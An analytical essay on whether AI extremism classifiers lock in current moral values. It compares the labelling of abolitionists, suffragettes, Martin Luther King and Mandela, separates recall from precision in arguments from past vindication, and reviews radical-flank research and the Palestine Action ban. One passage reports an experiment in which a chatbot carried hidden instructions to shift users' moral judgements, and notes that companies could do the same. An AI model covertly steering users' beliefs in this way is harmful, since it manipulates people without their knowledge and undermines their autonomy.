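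Mill believed that Christianity survived in the Roman Empire because the persecutions were short and occasional, with long intervals in which believers could spread their message almost undisturbed. Human censors, the only kind Mill knew, leave such intervals because they tire, look away, or sometimes privately agree with the dissenter. Software could remove these intervals because it can score every post on a platform at every hour.

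A classifier's consistency also makes it easier to test. A researcher with access could feed it Pankhurst's speeches and those of the Ulster leaders and compare the scores, which nobody could do with a Home Secretary. The fault predates classifiers, but continuous enforcement could still make it worse.

### Can a model fix present values in place?

Some critics also argue that a model trained on the judgements of one period slows the revision of those judgements by applying them to millions of people. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), an early statement of this worry, listed "exclusionary norms" among 21 risks. If a model learns from its training text that a family always consists of a father, a mother and a child, it can disadvantage people with other kinds of family.

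In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) called the society-wide entrenchment of such values "lock-in" and built tools to study it. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from the 13th to the 21st century, nearly all of it in English, and trained two language models for each century, 18 in all, to stand in for people of that period. They set three tasks for methods of training an AI system on human values. The first was to keep up with values as they changed from century to century, and the second was to predict later values from earlier ones. In the third, the AI system and the simulated people influenced each other.

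Extending the latest trend in a straight line was not the best method on any task, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to protect dissidents who will later be vindicated by predicting where opinion is heading. But the researchers called their results exploratory and admitted that the models captured historical values only to a limited degree. They also built every model on Llama 3, so even the 13th-century version had already been trained on 21st-century text.

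*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) tests parts of this mechanism by modelling a group of people who each try to estimate an unknown quantity and who all consult one AI system. The system pools their beliefs and reports the result. Each person treats the report as new evidence, although it already includes their own earlier belief, so they count that belief twice and become more confident. The system then learns from their updated beliefs, and the cycle repeats.

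Let N − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the weight the system gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the system's. The group settles on a false answer if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people and both weights at 0.09, the product is 0.81 and the group eventually finds the truth. Raising both weights to 0.11 brings the product to 1.21, which passes the threshold, and the group becomes ever more certain of something false. People tend to give less weight to a source that pools more strangers, so a large population is less likely to pass the threshold than its size suggests.

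The researchers also examined real conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. After some new versions were released, the variety of ideas in users' messages dropped suddenly and stayed lower, as the hypothesis predicts. In other cases, variety rose. A change in who was using the service could also explain a drop.

Experiments on individuals give clearer results. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with a chatbot that argued either from fixed moral rules or from consequences. Afterwards the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their attachment to rules and by 0.98 in their concern for consequences. Two weeks later the gaps had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), the chatbot had hidden instructions to raise a user's rating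 of an immoral event if it started below the midpoint of the scale and to lower it if it started above. A company could use similar instructions to draw people away from either extreme.

Moral movements last much longer than two weeks. Lyu and colleagues also shifted people's views in whichever direction they had programmed, so a reformer could use the same technique to unsettle accepted opinion.

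These studies concern chatbots, which argue with people. An extremism classifier would have to entrench values differently, by learning an old rule from a company's past decisions. For example, a program trained on users whom Twitter had sanctioned would learn the rules Twitter applied at the time. This mechanism is plausible, but the chatbot experiments don't show that it has delayed any moral change.

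### Retraining

The claim that software freezes moral opinion is also too strong, because a company can retrain a classifier whenever it likes. If the classifier works from a written policy, staff can change the policy in an afternoon, far faster than they could change the minds of thousands of moderators. Companies do revise their rules, as Meta did when it narrowed its ban on praise for listed groups.

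But someone has to decide that the old rule was wrong, and the people best placed to argue that it was may be the ones whose posts the company has removed. Frequent updates don't solve the problem either. *ProgressGym* argues that a model which merely follows current values still tends to reinforce them. A revision can also make a rule stricter, as happened with Meta's rule on the word "antifa".

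Williams recommends making policies easy to undo. As a warning, he cites the Corwin Amendment, which Congress passed in 1861. If the states had ratified it, it would have barred the federal government from ever abolishing slavery. He prefers sunset clauses, under which a policy lapses unless people who have lived with it choose to keep it. A classifier's rules, and the labels made under them, could similarly expire after a few years unless reviewers examine what each rule flagged and renew it.

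## What abolitionists, suffragettes and civil rights activists were called, and what they did

The abolitionist, suffragette and civil rights movements each included some people who used weapons and others who never did, and the authorities often gave both the same label. People on either side of the argument who cite these movements tend to overlook such differences. Whether a label was wrong depends on what the person given it had done.

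### Abolitionists and the mail

In the summer of 1835 the American Anti-Slavery Society mailed thousands of antislavery tracts from New York to addresses in the South. Slaveholders called the mail incendiary and insurrectionary, according to Literary Hub. On the night of 29 July a group called the Lynch Men forced open a window of the Charleston post office with a crowbar and took the sacks of tracts. They burned the tracts the next night, along with effigies of three leading abolitionists. The historian Richard John, in an account on the history site Bunk, puts the crowd at 2,000, about a seventh of the city's white population. Other estimates range from hundreds to 3,000. New Orleans had offered a reward for Arthur Tappan, the society's president. *New method of assorting the mail, as practised by Southern slave-holders*, a print of the raid in the Library of Congress, shows the sum, $20,000,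 on a sign on the post office wall.

Charleston's postmaster, Alfred Huger, then arranged a guard for incoming mail and held back any "incendiary" publications in his office, according to the Zinn Education Project. His superior in Washington, Amos Kendall, admitted that he had no legal authority to exclude the pamphlets but would not order Huger to deliver them. *Amos Kendall*, by the USPS historian, quotes Kendall's explanation that officials had a duty to obey the law but "a higher one" to their communities.

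President Andrew Jackson described abolitionist tracts as "intended to instigate the slaves to insurrection" and asked Congress for "severe penalties" for anyone who mailed them. The Senate refused, but New York postmaster Samuel Gouverneur stopped accepting abolitionist mail addressed to Southern states. According to Library of America (2016), that policy lasted, with varying effectiveness, until the Civil War. A few officials who controlled the mail thus cut off much of the abolitionists' access to Southern readers, although Congress never made a rule against them.

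Jackson accused the abolitionists of intending their tracts to start a revolt, but nothing in their programme supports that. In the society's founding declaration of 1833, William Lloyd Garrison, its best-known writer, had asked enslaved people to reject violence as a way to freedom, and the society addressed its mail mainly to prominent white people. Southern officials still had reason to be afraid, because a pamphlet can stir up people it was not addressed to, and in 1831 Nat Turner had led a slave revolt in Virginia that killed more than 50 white people.

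Many slave states went further and banned possession of such literature, or at least sharing it with slaves. In 1847 the Boston writer Caroline Dall published the story of Sherry Williams, a free black man who carried a hymnal from Pennsylvania to Maryland without thinking about the abolitionist songs in it. A ban on possession covers a hymnal as well as a plan for revolt, much as a hash matches a video no matter who uploads it.

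In May 1836 the House of Representatives also voted 117 to 68 to lay aside petitions about slavery without debating, printing or reading them, according to DocsTeach, the US National Archives' teaching site. Gruberg (2009) writes in *Gag Rule in Congress* that Northern Democrats supported this "gag rule" because they regarded the petitions as inflammatory and a threat to the Union. They also complained, more plausibly, that the petitions took up too much time. Abolitionists sent more than 130,000 in 1837–38 asking for an end to slavery in Washington, DC, according to the National Archives' *Struggles over Slavery*.

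Petitioning is a peaceful form of politics, and the Constitution protects it by name. In *Civil Liberties and the Antislavery Controversy*, Wiecek argues that the disputes over the mail and the gag rule linked white people's own freedom to communicate with the cause of the slave. John Quincy Adams, a former president who was never an abolitionist, fought the gag rule on those grounds, arguing that the House should hear petitions whatever its members thought of slavery. Opponents moved to censure him for antislavery agitation in 1842, and members shelved the motion by only 106 votes to 93, according to the U.S. House of Representatives. As antislavery feeling grew in the North, more Northern members joined him, and in 1844 the House repealed the rule by 108 to 80.

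Slavery lasted until 1865. Adams had won the dispute over petitions two decades earlier because members could agree with him about petitions without agreeing about slavery. This is a point in favour of rules that apply regardless of the cause.

### Garrison and John Brown

The charge that failed against the mail campaign fits John Brown much better. In 1856 Brown led a party that killed five pro-slavery settlers in Kansas. On the night of 16 October 1859 he and his followers attacked the federal armory, arsenal and rifle factory at Harpers Ferry, Virginia. According to Teaching American History's *Raid at Harper's Ferry*, they planned to arm the local slaves and lead them in rebellion, but failed to spread the alarm and were soon trapped in the armory. Both sides suffered casualties before troops captured Brown on 18 October. Virginia convicted him of treason, murder and conspiring with slaves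 to rebel, and hanged him on 2 December.

The raid puzzled Garrison at first. In a letter of 1 November, reproduced in The Liberator Files' *John Brown at Harpers Ferry*, he wrote that it looked "utterly lacking in common sense", although he thought Brown's conduct since his capture sublime. By the day of the hanging he was defending Brown. In *Speech on John Brown*, he told a meeting that anyone who called Brown a traitor was slandering him, and that Brown had hoped to bring about a peaceful exodus of slaves from Virginia.

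That account of Brown's plan comes from his own statements at his trial, and the record is disputed. He may well have hoped to avoid a massacre, but a peaceful exodus would not obviously have required a federal arsenal, and the killings in Kansas make his word harder to trust.

In the same speech Garrison, who still described himself as a man of peace, wished success to every slave insurrection in the South. If Jackson had made his 1835 accusation that Garrison encouraged revolt in 1859 instead, it would have had some basis. Labels can become accurate or inaccurate as people change, so a label recorded without a date will be wrong for one of the two years.

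### Suffragists and suffragettes

"Suffragist" meant anyone who supported votes for women. The *Daily Mail* coined "suffragette" in 1906 for those who favoured militant action, according to Findmypast's *Suffragette collection*. The National Archives in London note that no suffrage society began with violence and most never endorsed militancy.

The best-known suffragist was Millicent Fawcett, who led the law-abiding National Union of Women's Suffrage Societies. She worked alongside Pankhurst's WSPU for years, but Baty (2007) reports in *Row erupts over suffragette tale* that in 1912 she protested that a small number of women had lost faith in argument and were "attempting to grasp by violence" what should come from conviction. Others took a middle position. Boyce writes that women who left the WSPU in 1907 founded the Women's Freedom League, which called itself militant but did not endorse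 attacks on people or property.

In the early years, even very mild behaviour was called "militant". Krista Cowman, a historian of the WSPU, dates the first act its members described that way to February 1904, when Christabel Pankhurst, Emmeline's daughter, got up uninvited at a Winston Churchill meeting and tried to amend a resolution. In a talk published in *Suffrage 100* (Riddell and Cowman, 2018), Cowman argues that these early protests were militant less because of the behaviour than because women were doing it. The women had learned this behaviour in socialist street politics, where interrupting was normal. If she is right, the word "militant" partly described the protesters' sex, though it sounded like a description of their methods.

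Opponents did not always distinguish between the two groups. When the Men's League for Women's Suffrage met in Hyde Park in 1913, a crowd told its members to "go home and make bombs". Officials seem to have been careless too. The file titles that Findmypast lists for the Wallace Collection, a London gallery, refer to extra police against "suffragists" and to a "suffragist outrage" at the National Gallery. Fawcett had condemned such attacks, but her members could expect to share the blame for them.

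### The attacks of 1912 to 1914

On 1 March 1912, about 150 women took hammers and stones from their pockets and smashed windows across London's West End at the same moment, according to the historian Elizabeth Crawford in BBC News' *Were extreme suffragettes regarded as terrorists?*. The women did not try to run, and police arrested an estimated 124. Over the next two years, some members of the Women's Social and Political Union (WSPU) began using fire and explosives.

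The number of attacks that followed is uncertain. C. J. Bearman counted 337 incidents that the WSPU's newspaper reported as its members' work, according to The Country Seat's *Inflamed passions* (2021). That article lists 31 attacks on country houses among them but warns that others are surely missing. The historian Fern Riddell finds 52 arson and bomb attacks in May 1913 alone, and in History Today's *Sanitising the Suffragettes* (2018) she writes of hundreds of bombs between 1912 and 1915. But she acknowledges that nobody knows how many of the attacks were bombings and how many were ordinary arson, because women started many of the fires with timed incendiary devices.

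Some of the attacks put strangers in danger. Riddell's *The Weaker Sex* describes four women who tried to set fire to Dublin's Theatre Royal in 1912 during a packed matinee that the prime minister was attending. They left a canister of gunpowder near the stage and threw petrol and lit matches into a projection booth full of flammable film. In Dundee, phosphorus that suffragettes had put in post boxes severely injured four postmen.

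On 9 April 1913 somebody left bombs on two trains running in opposite directions between Waterloo and Kingston. A porter found the first in a crowded third-class carriage before it went off, and the second exploded as its train pulled into Kingston. Prospect's *Treating protesters like terrorists isn't new* (2022) describes the first as a timed device in a wooden box packed with bullets, scraps of lead and jagged metal. Its contents and location make it hard to describe as an attack on property.

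Suffragette leaders maintained that they harmed only property. In 1913 Emmeline Pankhurst said militancy rested on a "deep and abiding reverence for human life". The women usually chose empty houses and, according to The Open University's *Were suffragettes terrorists?*, checked beforehand that no person or animal was inside. Lillian Lenton, who once told a magistrate that she aimed to burn two houses a week, still had doubts about bombs. She recalled that the rule was to risk no one's life but one's own, and that with a bomb "you can't be quite one hundred per cent sure".

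### Photographs, closed galleries and prison

By the end of 1912 the courts had sent 240 people to prison for suffragette militancy. Many went on hunger strike and the authorities force-fed them, which the historian June Purvis calls torture. Police had used violence against suffragettes before the bombings began. On 18 November 1910, known as Black Friday, they kicked and punched women demonstrating in London and pinched some women's breasts. After suffragette attacks escalated in 1913, the government banned the WSPU from holding open-air meetings.

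Scotland Yard also built what was in effect a watch list. According to the London Museum, in 1913 it hired a photographer who hid in a van in the yard of Holloway prison and photographed suffragettes with a long lens as they exercised. Some pictures came from a prison in Manchester. The police sent copies to museums and galleries so staff could keep the women out. The National Portrait Gallery's *'Surveillance Photograph of Militant Suffragettes' Portrait Print* dates the gallery's set to 1914, and the Wallace Collection kept a file with descriptions and photographs of 18 women.

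A sheet of photographs is useful only if it includes the next attacker, and historians disagree about how likely that was. Bearman (2007), in *An Army Without Discipline*, examined more than thirty WSPU demonstrations in 1909 and concluded that employees or "professional" militants had carried out or led them. Riddell cites a University of Manchester study that found 1,214 court appearances by suffragette activists between 1906 and 1914. Most of those women had been in court over suffrage only once before, which makes her doubt that a handful did everything. She also thinks single women such as Kitty Marion, a music hall performer, carried out attacks all over the country. Both historians may be partly right, since a small core could have set most of the bombs while hundreds of others broke windows.

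Some galleries used a much cruder test and excluded all women. This rule had perfect recall for female attackers but a 100% false-positive rate among harmless women.

### Were the suffragettes terrorists?

Most newspapers called the attacks "outrages", the word they also used for attacks by Irish republicans. Crawford told the BBC that people at the time would not have used the term terrorism. But when a bomb damaged Lloyd George's unfinished house in February 1913, the *Pall Mall Gazette* ran the headline "SUFFRAGETTE TERRORISM", which Riddell believes is the first identifiable use of the phrase. The WSPU itself sometimes printed reports of its members' attacks under the heading "Reign of Terror".

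Riddell thinks that all violent suffragette acts can be viewed as terror, because the women meant to change minds by threats rather than reason. She asks whether historians would hesitate to use the word "terror" if the speaker who declared war on the government had been a man. In her view, the gentler version of the story came from former suffragettes, who in the 1920s and 1930s assembled the archive that many historians have since relied on. One of them, who was planning a memoir of Emily Wilding Davison, wrote to ask a colleague whether she should "leave out the bombs".

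June Purvis, a biographer of Emmeline Pankhurst, rejects the label "terrorist". In *Suffragette actions were not terrorism*, a letter to the *Guardian* in June 2018, she pointed out that the state charged the women under an 1861 law on damage to property, not as terrorists. She added that they "aimed to kill no one", and quoted Mary Leigh, one of the women who attacked the Dublin theatre, who recalled that Pankhurst's orders forbade killing even a cat or a canary. But three suffragettes, Purvis wrote, died as a result of the state's brutality. In *An Interview with June Purvis* (Blue Stocking, 2016), she attributed the hostile picture of suffragettes to male historians who treated them as deviant and hysterical.

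The argument about the charges is weak, because Britain had no terrorism offences in 1913. Leigh's memory of the orders deserves more weight, but she was very old when she described them. Her account is also hard to reconcile with what she did in Dublin, where she also threw a hatchet towards the prime minister and cut another politician's ear. The leaders may have forbidden killing while some followers took risks that could easily have killed people. That would fit nearly all the evidence that Riddell and Purvis cite.

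Historians also mean different things by "terrorist". When Bearman compared the suffragettes with modern Islamic terrorists in 2007, Purvis replied that they were "not terrorists but radical fighters in a just cause", which implies that a just cause counts against the label. The judges in *R v F* rejected that reading of British law. Riddell's description of the suffragettes as terrorists is fairly easy to defend under the Terrorism Act 2000, because the Act covers serious damage to property. Cowman takes a middle position, accepting that people at the time would have considered the women terrorists but noting that the women were completely outside the system they were told to work within.

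People in Britain changed their minds about votes for women sooner than about the suffragettes' bombs. In 1918 Parliament enfranchised women over 30 who met a property qualification, and in 1928 it gave women the vote on the same terms as men. Historians still dispute whether militancy brought this about. Harrison (1996), in *A good cause force-fed by militants*, argues that it delayed votes for women. Tombs notes that a suffrage bill had once won a Commons vote by 299 to 189, and attributes the failure of later bills partly to a reaction against the violence, along with opposition from Irish nationalists and Liberal fears of creating Conservative voters. Riddell thinks militancy both hurt and helped the cause, because it alienated the public but left ministers afraid after the war that it would start again. Nobody can test this properly, since the war interrupted the campaign in 1914.

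### Martin Luther King and the FBI

Martin Luther King's campaigns used boycotts, marches and sit-ins. He broke the law openly, and in Birmingham defied a court order against marching, but he told his followers not to strike back even when they were beaten. The FBI nevertheless treated him as a threat to national security. The fullest account of this comes from the Church Committee, a Senate investigation of the intelligence agencies that published its final report in 1976.

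In August 1963 the FBI's domestic intelligence division reported that the Communist Party had largely failed to influence black Americans. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, rejected the finding. A week later, two days after King's "I have a dream" speech at the March on Washington, the head of the division wrote that Hoover had been right and called King the "most dangerous Negro of the future in this Nation". The evidence about the Communist Party had hardly changed in that week, but the staff had learned what their director wanted to hear. A classifier trained on the bureau's files would have learned to reproduce judgments made to suit him.

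The suspicion began with Stanley Levison, one of King's closest advisers, who had been involved in the Communist Party's finances in the early 1950s. But the Church Committee saw no evidence that he had tried to use the civil rights movement for the party's purposes.

Attorney General Robert Kennedy approved wiretaps on Martin Luther King Jr. in October 1963, and FBI agents later hid microphones in his hotel rooms. In November 1964 the bureau mailed him a tape of the recordings with an anonymous letter that King and his colleagues understood as a suggestion that he kill himself. The Senate's Church Committee concluded that from December 1963 until his death in 1968 the FBI had tried to "neutralize" him as a civil rights leader.

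In August 1967 the FBI started a programme against what it called "Black Nationalist – Hate Groups". Its targets included the Nation of Islam and the Deacons for Defense, who carried guns to protect black communities, but also King's organisation, the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, which was founded on nonviolence. The programme's supervisor later told the committee that the label had covered many organisations that were simply mostly black.

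In a memo of March 1968, the FBI set the goal of preventing the rise of a "messiah" who could unify militant black nationalists. It named King as a possible candidate if he abandoned his "supposed" obedience to nonviolence. By then the bureau had moved from accusing him of violence to predicting that he might turn to it, as people do when they use a risk checklist, and it treated his consistent refusal as a pose.

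The public disliked the civil rights movement's tactics far more than people now remember. In 1961 Gallup found that 22% of Americans approved of the Freedom Riders, who rode interstate buses through the South to challenge segregation, and 61% disapproved. Shortly before the 1963 March on Washington, 23% of those who had heard about it viewed it favourably and 60% unfavourably. In 1964, 74% told Gallup that mass demonstrations by black Americans were more likely to hurt the cause of racial equality than to help it. In 1966 a Harris poll found that 85% of white respondents thought demonstrations had hurt the advancement of black people's rights.

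Yet in October 1964 Gallup also found that 58% approved of the new Civil Rights Act and 31% opposed it. So a majority had accepted King's central demand while objecting to the protests for it. King had aimed his letter from Birmingham jail, in which he accepted the word "extremist", at people who held both views.

King's own ratings fell during the mid-1960s. In May 1963, 41% of Americans rated him favourably and 37% unfavourably. By August 1966, when he was campaigning against housing segregation in Chicago and had begun to criticise the Vietnam War, 63% rated him unfavourably and only about a third favourably. Opinion of him improved after his death. Congress created a national holiday in his honour in 1983, and in 2011 Gallup found that 94% viewed him favourably. If a company had asked the public in 1966 which leaders its software should treat as unacceptable, King might well have been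 among them.

### Nelson Mandela and the African National Congress

Nelson Mandela took up arms after his party, the African National Congress (ANC), had peacefully opposed white rule in South Africa for decades. In March 1960, police killed 69 people at a protest in Sharpeville, and the government banned the ANC soon afterwards. Mandela then helped found an armed wing, Umkhonto we Sizwe, which began bombing government installations in December 1961.

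At his trial in 1964, Mandela admitted that he had planned sabotage. He said that he and his colleagues had considered four forms of violence: sabotage, guerrilla warfare, terrorism and open revolution. They chose sabotage first because it did not involve loss of life and offered the best hope for race relations later. The judge sentenced him to life in prison. Black South Africans could not vote, so Mandela, like Pankhurst, had no lawful way to remove the government he was attacking.

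The ANC's armed wing went beyond sabotage. In May 1983, when Mandela had been in prison for two decades, it set off a car bomb in Church Street, Pretoria, that killed 19 people. In 1985 the government offered to release him if he renounced violence, and he refused. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission investigated the period after white rule had ended. It accepted that apartheid was a crime against humanity but judged the ANC's methods separately from its cause, and held the ANC responsible for gross violations of human rights.

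Foreign governments called the ANC "terrorist" long after many of their own citizens had changed their minds. In 1986 the US Congress overrode President Reagan's veto to impose sanctions on South Africa. The next year Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, described the ANC as a typical terrorist organisation, and in 1988 the Pentagon included it in a published guide to terrorist groups. Mandela left prison in 1990, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1993 and became president in 1994.

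Even then he needed special permission to enter the United States. The obstacle was general immigration law rather than the terrorist watch list that people often blame. The law bars members of groups that have engaged in terrorist activity, which it defines to include using explosives or firearms to endanger people or cause substantial damage to property, for almost any motive except personal gain. It makes no exception for people who fight a tyranny. ANC members therefore needed waivers, and Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice told senators in 2008 that she found it embarrassing to have to grant one to Mandela. On 1 July that year President George W. Bush signed an act that let officials exempt ANC members from the bar for what they had done against apartheid.

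Officials had read Mandela's record correctly and applied the law as written, but by 2008 almost nobody in Congress wanted the result. Eighteen years after his release, legislators wrote an exception for the African National Congress and left the general definition in place for members of less famous movements.

### Two definitions applied to the cases

The table applies two definitions to these cases. The first, from the British Terrorism Act, is based on methods. The second is based on beliefs and covers opposition to the basic order the state defended at the time.

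The belief-based definition covers nearly all of these activists, including those who only wrote, petitioned and marched. Only King's case is doubtful, because he could fairly claim that the Constitution was on his side and that Alabama was defying it. Anyone who now accepts these movements' demands has to count the definition's flags on the others as rule errors.

The method-based definition does much better. It clears Garrison's mail campaign, Fawcett and King, and flags Brown, the WSPU of 1912 to 1914 and Mandela's armed wing, all of whom used the methods it describes. Whether those flags are also rule errors depends on whether force was justified in each case, which people who agree about slavery or apartheid can still dispute.

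The labels themselves lend less support to the case for neutral rules. Jackson spoke of insurrection, the Hyde Park crowd of bombs and the FBI of hate groups. All of them accused peaceful people of dangerous methods or motives. The rule they appealed to was often sound, but they had the facts wrong, and their mistakes all went against people who were challenging the existing order.

| Case | Label at the time | Method-based definition | Belief-based definition | Verdict on the label |
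|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garrison's society, 1835 | Inciting slave revolt | Not flagged | Flagged | Factual error about intent; the bans on antislavery literature were rule errors |
| John Brown, 1859 | Traitor, insurrectionist | Flagged | Flagged | Accurate about methods, though his exact plan is disputed |
| Fawcett's suffragists | Confused with the bombers | Not flagged | Flagged | Factual error |
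| WSPU, 1912–14 | Outrages, terrorism | Flagged | Flagged | Accurate about methods under today's British law; Purvis disputes the word |
| King, 1963–68 | Communist threat, hate group | Not flagged | Flagged by Alabama's order, arguably not by the Constitution's | Factual error |
| Mandela, from 1961 | Terrorist | Flagged | Flagged | Accurate under broad definitions that include sabotage; Congress in effect treated the result as a rule error in 2008 |

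## Whether past vindication says anything about dissidents today

Supporters of militant groups often point out that people once called the abolitionists, the suffragettes and Martin Luther King extremists too. One vindicated extremist is enough to show that the label doesn't prove someone wrong, even when it is widely applied. But people usually make the comparison to suggest that their own group's cause is more likely to be right, and a list of vindicated movements isn't enough to show that.

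### The movements missing from the list

Suppose a country had 1,000 protest movements over two centuries. Later generations vindicated 20 of them, and opponents had called 18 of those 20 extremist. Somebody judging a newly labelled movement, however, needs to know what share of labelled movements later generations vindicated. That share depends on how many of the other 980 movements opponents also called extremist. The table gives three invented possibilities.

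| Labelled, out of the 980 never vindicated | All labelled movements | Share of labelled movements later vindicated |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 60 | 30% |
| 282 | 300 | 6% |
| 882 | 900 | 2% |

The list of vindicated movements is the same in every row. In the last row, opponents denounce nine in ten movements of every kind, so a labelled movement has the same 2% chance of winning acceptance as any other. In the middle row, a labelled movement's chance is three times as high, which could happen if opponents rarely denounce movements that ask for little. Even then, 94% of the labelled movements never win acceptance.

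This confuses recall with precision. In this example, 90% of future heroes are labeled "extremist" (recall), but the share of people with that label who become heroes (precision) could be 30% or 2%.

Nobody has counted how many dissident movements were later vindicated and how many were not. A historian would have to decide what counts as a movement and track down hundreds of small ones that left few traces. The historian would also have to leave out recent movements or mark them undecided, because a movement can look like a failure for decades before it succeeds, as abolitionism did. Counting from memory is less reliable still, since statues and public holidays make the successful movements easier to remember.

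Many movements labelled extremist have not been vindicated by later generations, and they come from most parts of politics. Britain banned Oswald Mosley's British Union of Fascists in 1940. The Red Army Faction, a communist group in West Germany, killed more than 30 people before it disbanded in 1998. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995. In 1961 and 1962 the Secret Army Organisation, known by its French initials OAS, bombed and shot people to keep Algeria French, and hardly anyone now thinks France should have kept it.

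Georges Bidault led the National Council of the Resistance during the German occupation, when the authorities called resisters terrorists, and he was later vindicated. In 1962 he set up a new body with the same name to fight Algerian independence. Having been right about the occupation was no evidence that he was right about Algeria.

Acceptance can also be temporary. In the early 1900s, Carry Nation smashed saloons in Kansas with a hatchet. The United States ratified a constitutional ban on alcohol sales in 1919, so anyone listing vindicated militants in 1920 would have had good reason to include her. The country repealed the ban in 1933.

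A better version of the argument ignores the label and looks for what the vindicated movements had in common. The abolitionists, the suffragettes, King and the African National Congress (ANC) all demanded that a group excluded by the law be given rights other people already had, while Mosley and the OAS did not. But opponents of abortion say they are making the same demand for fetuses, and animal rights campaigners make a similar one for animals. Whoever applies the test has to decide which groups are entitled to the right, and that is usually what the dispute is about.

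### A demand can be right when the methods are wrong

Vindication here applies only to a movement's central demand. Nearly everyone in Britain now accepts votes for women, but that doesn't mean they accept setting fire to a full theatre as a way to win them. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission likewise judged the ANC's cause separately from its methods.

People find it easier to distinguish a movement's cause from its methods when they dislike the movement. Between 1993 and 2015, attackers murdered 11 people at American abortion clinics or because of their work there. In 2022 the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, as opponents of abortion had demanded for half a century. Americans remain divided over abortion, so this was a legal victory and not a vindication. Even if every American came to agree with the ruling, that would not show that the murders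 were right.

A militant group that compares itself with the suffragettes still has to argue both that its demand is right and that the demand justifies its methods. The second argument depends partly on whether the methods work, because damage that doesn't advance a cause hurts people without achieving anything.

### Do militant wings help a movement?

Social scientists call the influence of a movement's militants on its moderates a radical flank effect. Militants may make the moderates look reasonable or discredit the whole movement. Herbert Haines introduced the term in the 1980s. In *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), he traced outside donations to seven American civil rights organisations from 1957 to 1970 and found that money for the moderate ones rose as black radicals became more prominent. Donors may have been trying to strengthen the moderates against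 the radicals. But many other things changed in those years, and Haines had no similar country without radicals to compare with.

The largest comparison, Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), covers much more ambitious campaigns. It includes 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. The mainly nonviolent ones succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Including failures avoids the worst of the selection problem, but a small peaceful campaign that the police crushed in its first week would probably still be missing from the data. People may also take up arms mainly where peaceful protest has no chance, which would make violence look less effective than it is.

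Chenoweth and Kurt Schock then studied militant wings in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (2015). Among 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns, those with an armed group fighting alongside them were no more likely to succeed. They also drew fewer participants, and smaller campaigns fail more often. However, riots did not count as armed challenges. In *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018), Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley pointed out that many campaigns classed as nonviolent included riots, and found that riots in undemocratic countries were associated with political liberalisation.

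Results from democracies conflict as well. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) studied black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Counties near nonviolent protests moved towards the Democrats by 1.6% to 2.5%. To estimate the effect of violent protests, Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, after King's assassination. Rain keeps people off the streets, and it should not otherwise affect an election seven months later. Wasow estimated that the violence moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5% to 7.9%, and that it probably decided the presidential election. The method assumes that rainy and dry regions would otherwise have voted alike, which is hard to check.

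Yet Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands reported in *Can Violent Protest Change Local Policy Support?* (2019) that voters in the Los Angeles area became more willing to fund public schools after the 1992 riot. They attributed the change to people whom the riot had moved to register and vote. The two findings are compatible, because a riot can frighten voters across a country and also mobilise sympathetic ones nearby.

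Most of this research concerns riots and armed struggle, whereas the suffragettes mainly attacked property, as do many present-day militants. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, tested such tactics in two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants supported a moderate animal rights or climate group more if they had read that another group in the movement used radical tactics. A radical programme without radical tactics had no such effect. But *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, reported experiments in which extreme tactics reduced support for the movements that used them. Together, the experiments suggest that militants can help their moderate allies while making themselves unpopular. They measured what people said shortly after reading a description,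 so they are weak evidence about a ten-year campaign.

The best-supported conclusion is that armed violence usually hurts a mass movement in the long run. The evidence on property damage is too thin and mixed to show that it will work or that it never does.

### The ban on Palestine Action

British judges have had to consider the comparison with past movements directly. Palestine Action, founded in 2020, wants to close down Elbit Systems UK, the British arm of Israel's largest military manufacturer. Its activists spray paint and smash equipment at Elbit's sites, and also target banks, insurers and landlords that deal with the company. According to the High Court's *R(Ammori) v SSHD* (2026), police counted 385 such actions.

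Government analysts assessed three of the 385 as terrorism because of serious damage to property. One took place at a Thales factory in Glasgow in 2022, and the other two at Elbit sites in Kent and Bristol in 2024. The Glasgow attack cost more than £1 million and damaged submarine parts. The sheriff who jailed the attackers described panic when smoke bombs landed where staff were evacuating.

The Bristol raid, at Filton, did the most harm to Palestine Action's claim to be non-violent. The analysts reported that activists entered the warehouse with sledgehammers, axes and whips, that two police officers and a security guard were hurt, and that one officer suffered a serious back injury from a sledgehammer. Prosecutors charged one defendant with causing grievous bodily harm with intent. The group called the people arrested "political prisoners" and published footage of the damaged property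 but not of the assaults.

Officials had been considering a ban on Palestine Action since late 2024. On 20 June 2025 activists broke into RAF Brize Norton, an air force base, and damaged two aircraft. The Home Secretary, Yvette Cooper, confirmed her decision to ban the group the same day, and the ban took effect on 5 July. Belonging to Palestine Action or inviting support for it is now punishable by up to 14 years in prison, and displaying something that suggests support by up to six months.

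Huda Ammori, a founder of Palestine Action, asked the courts to overturn the ban on the group. She argued that it stood in the tradition of Gandhi's campaign against the salt laws and the American civil rights movement. On 13 February 2026 the High Court called the premise of that argument false. The judges defined civil disobedience much as Rawls did, and found that the group's campaign did not fit the definition. The group's *Underground Manual* told readers to form secret cells, avoid arrest and destroy incriminating material. Ammori said its style was "tongue-in-cheek", but the judges read it as an invitation to commit criminal damage. They also thought the group was trying to intimidate companies into ending their business with Elbit rather than to persuade anybody.

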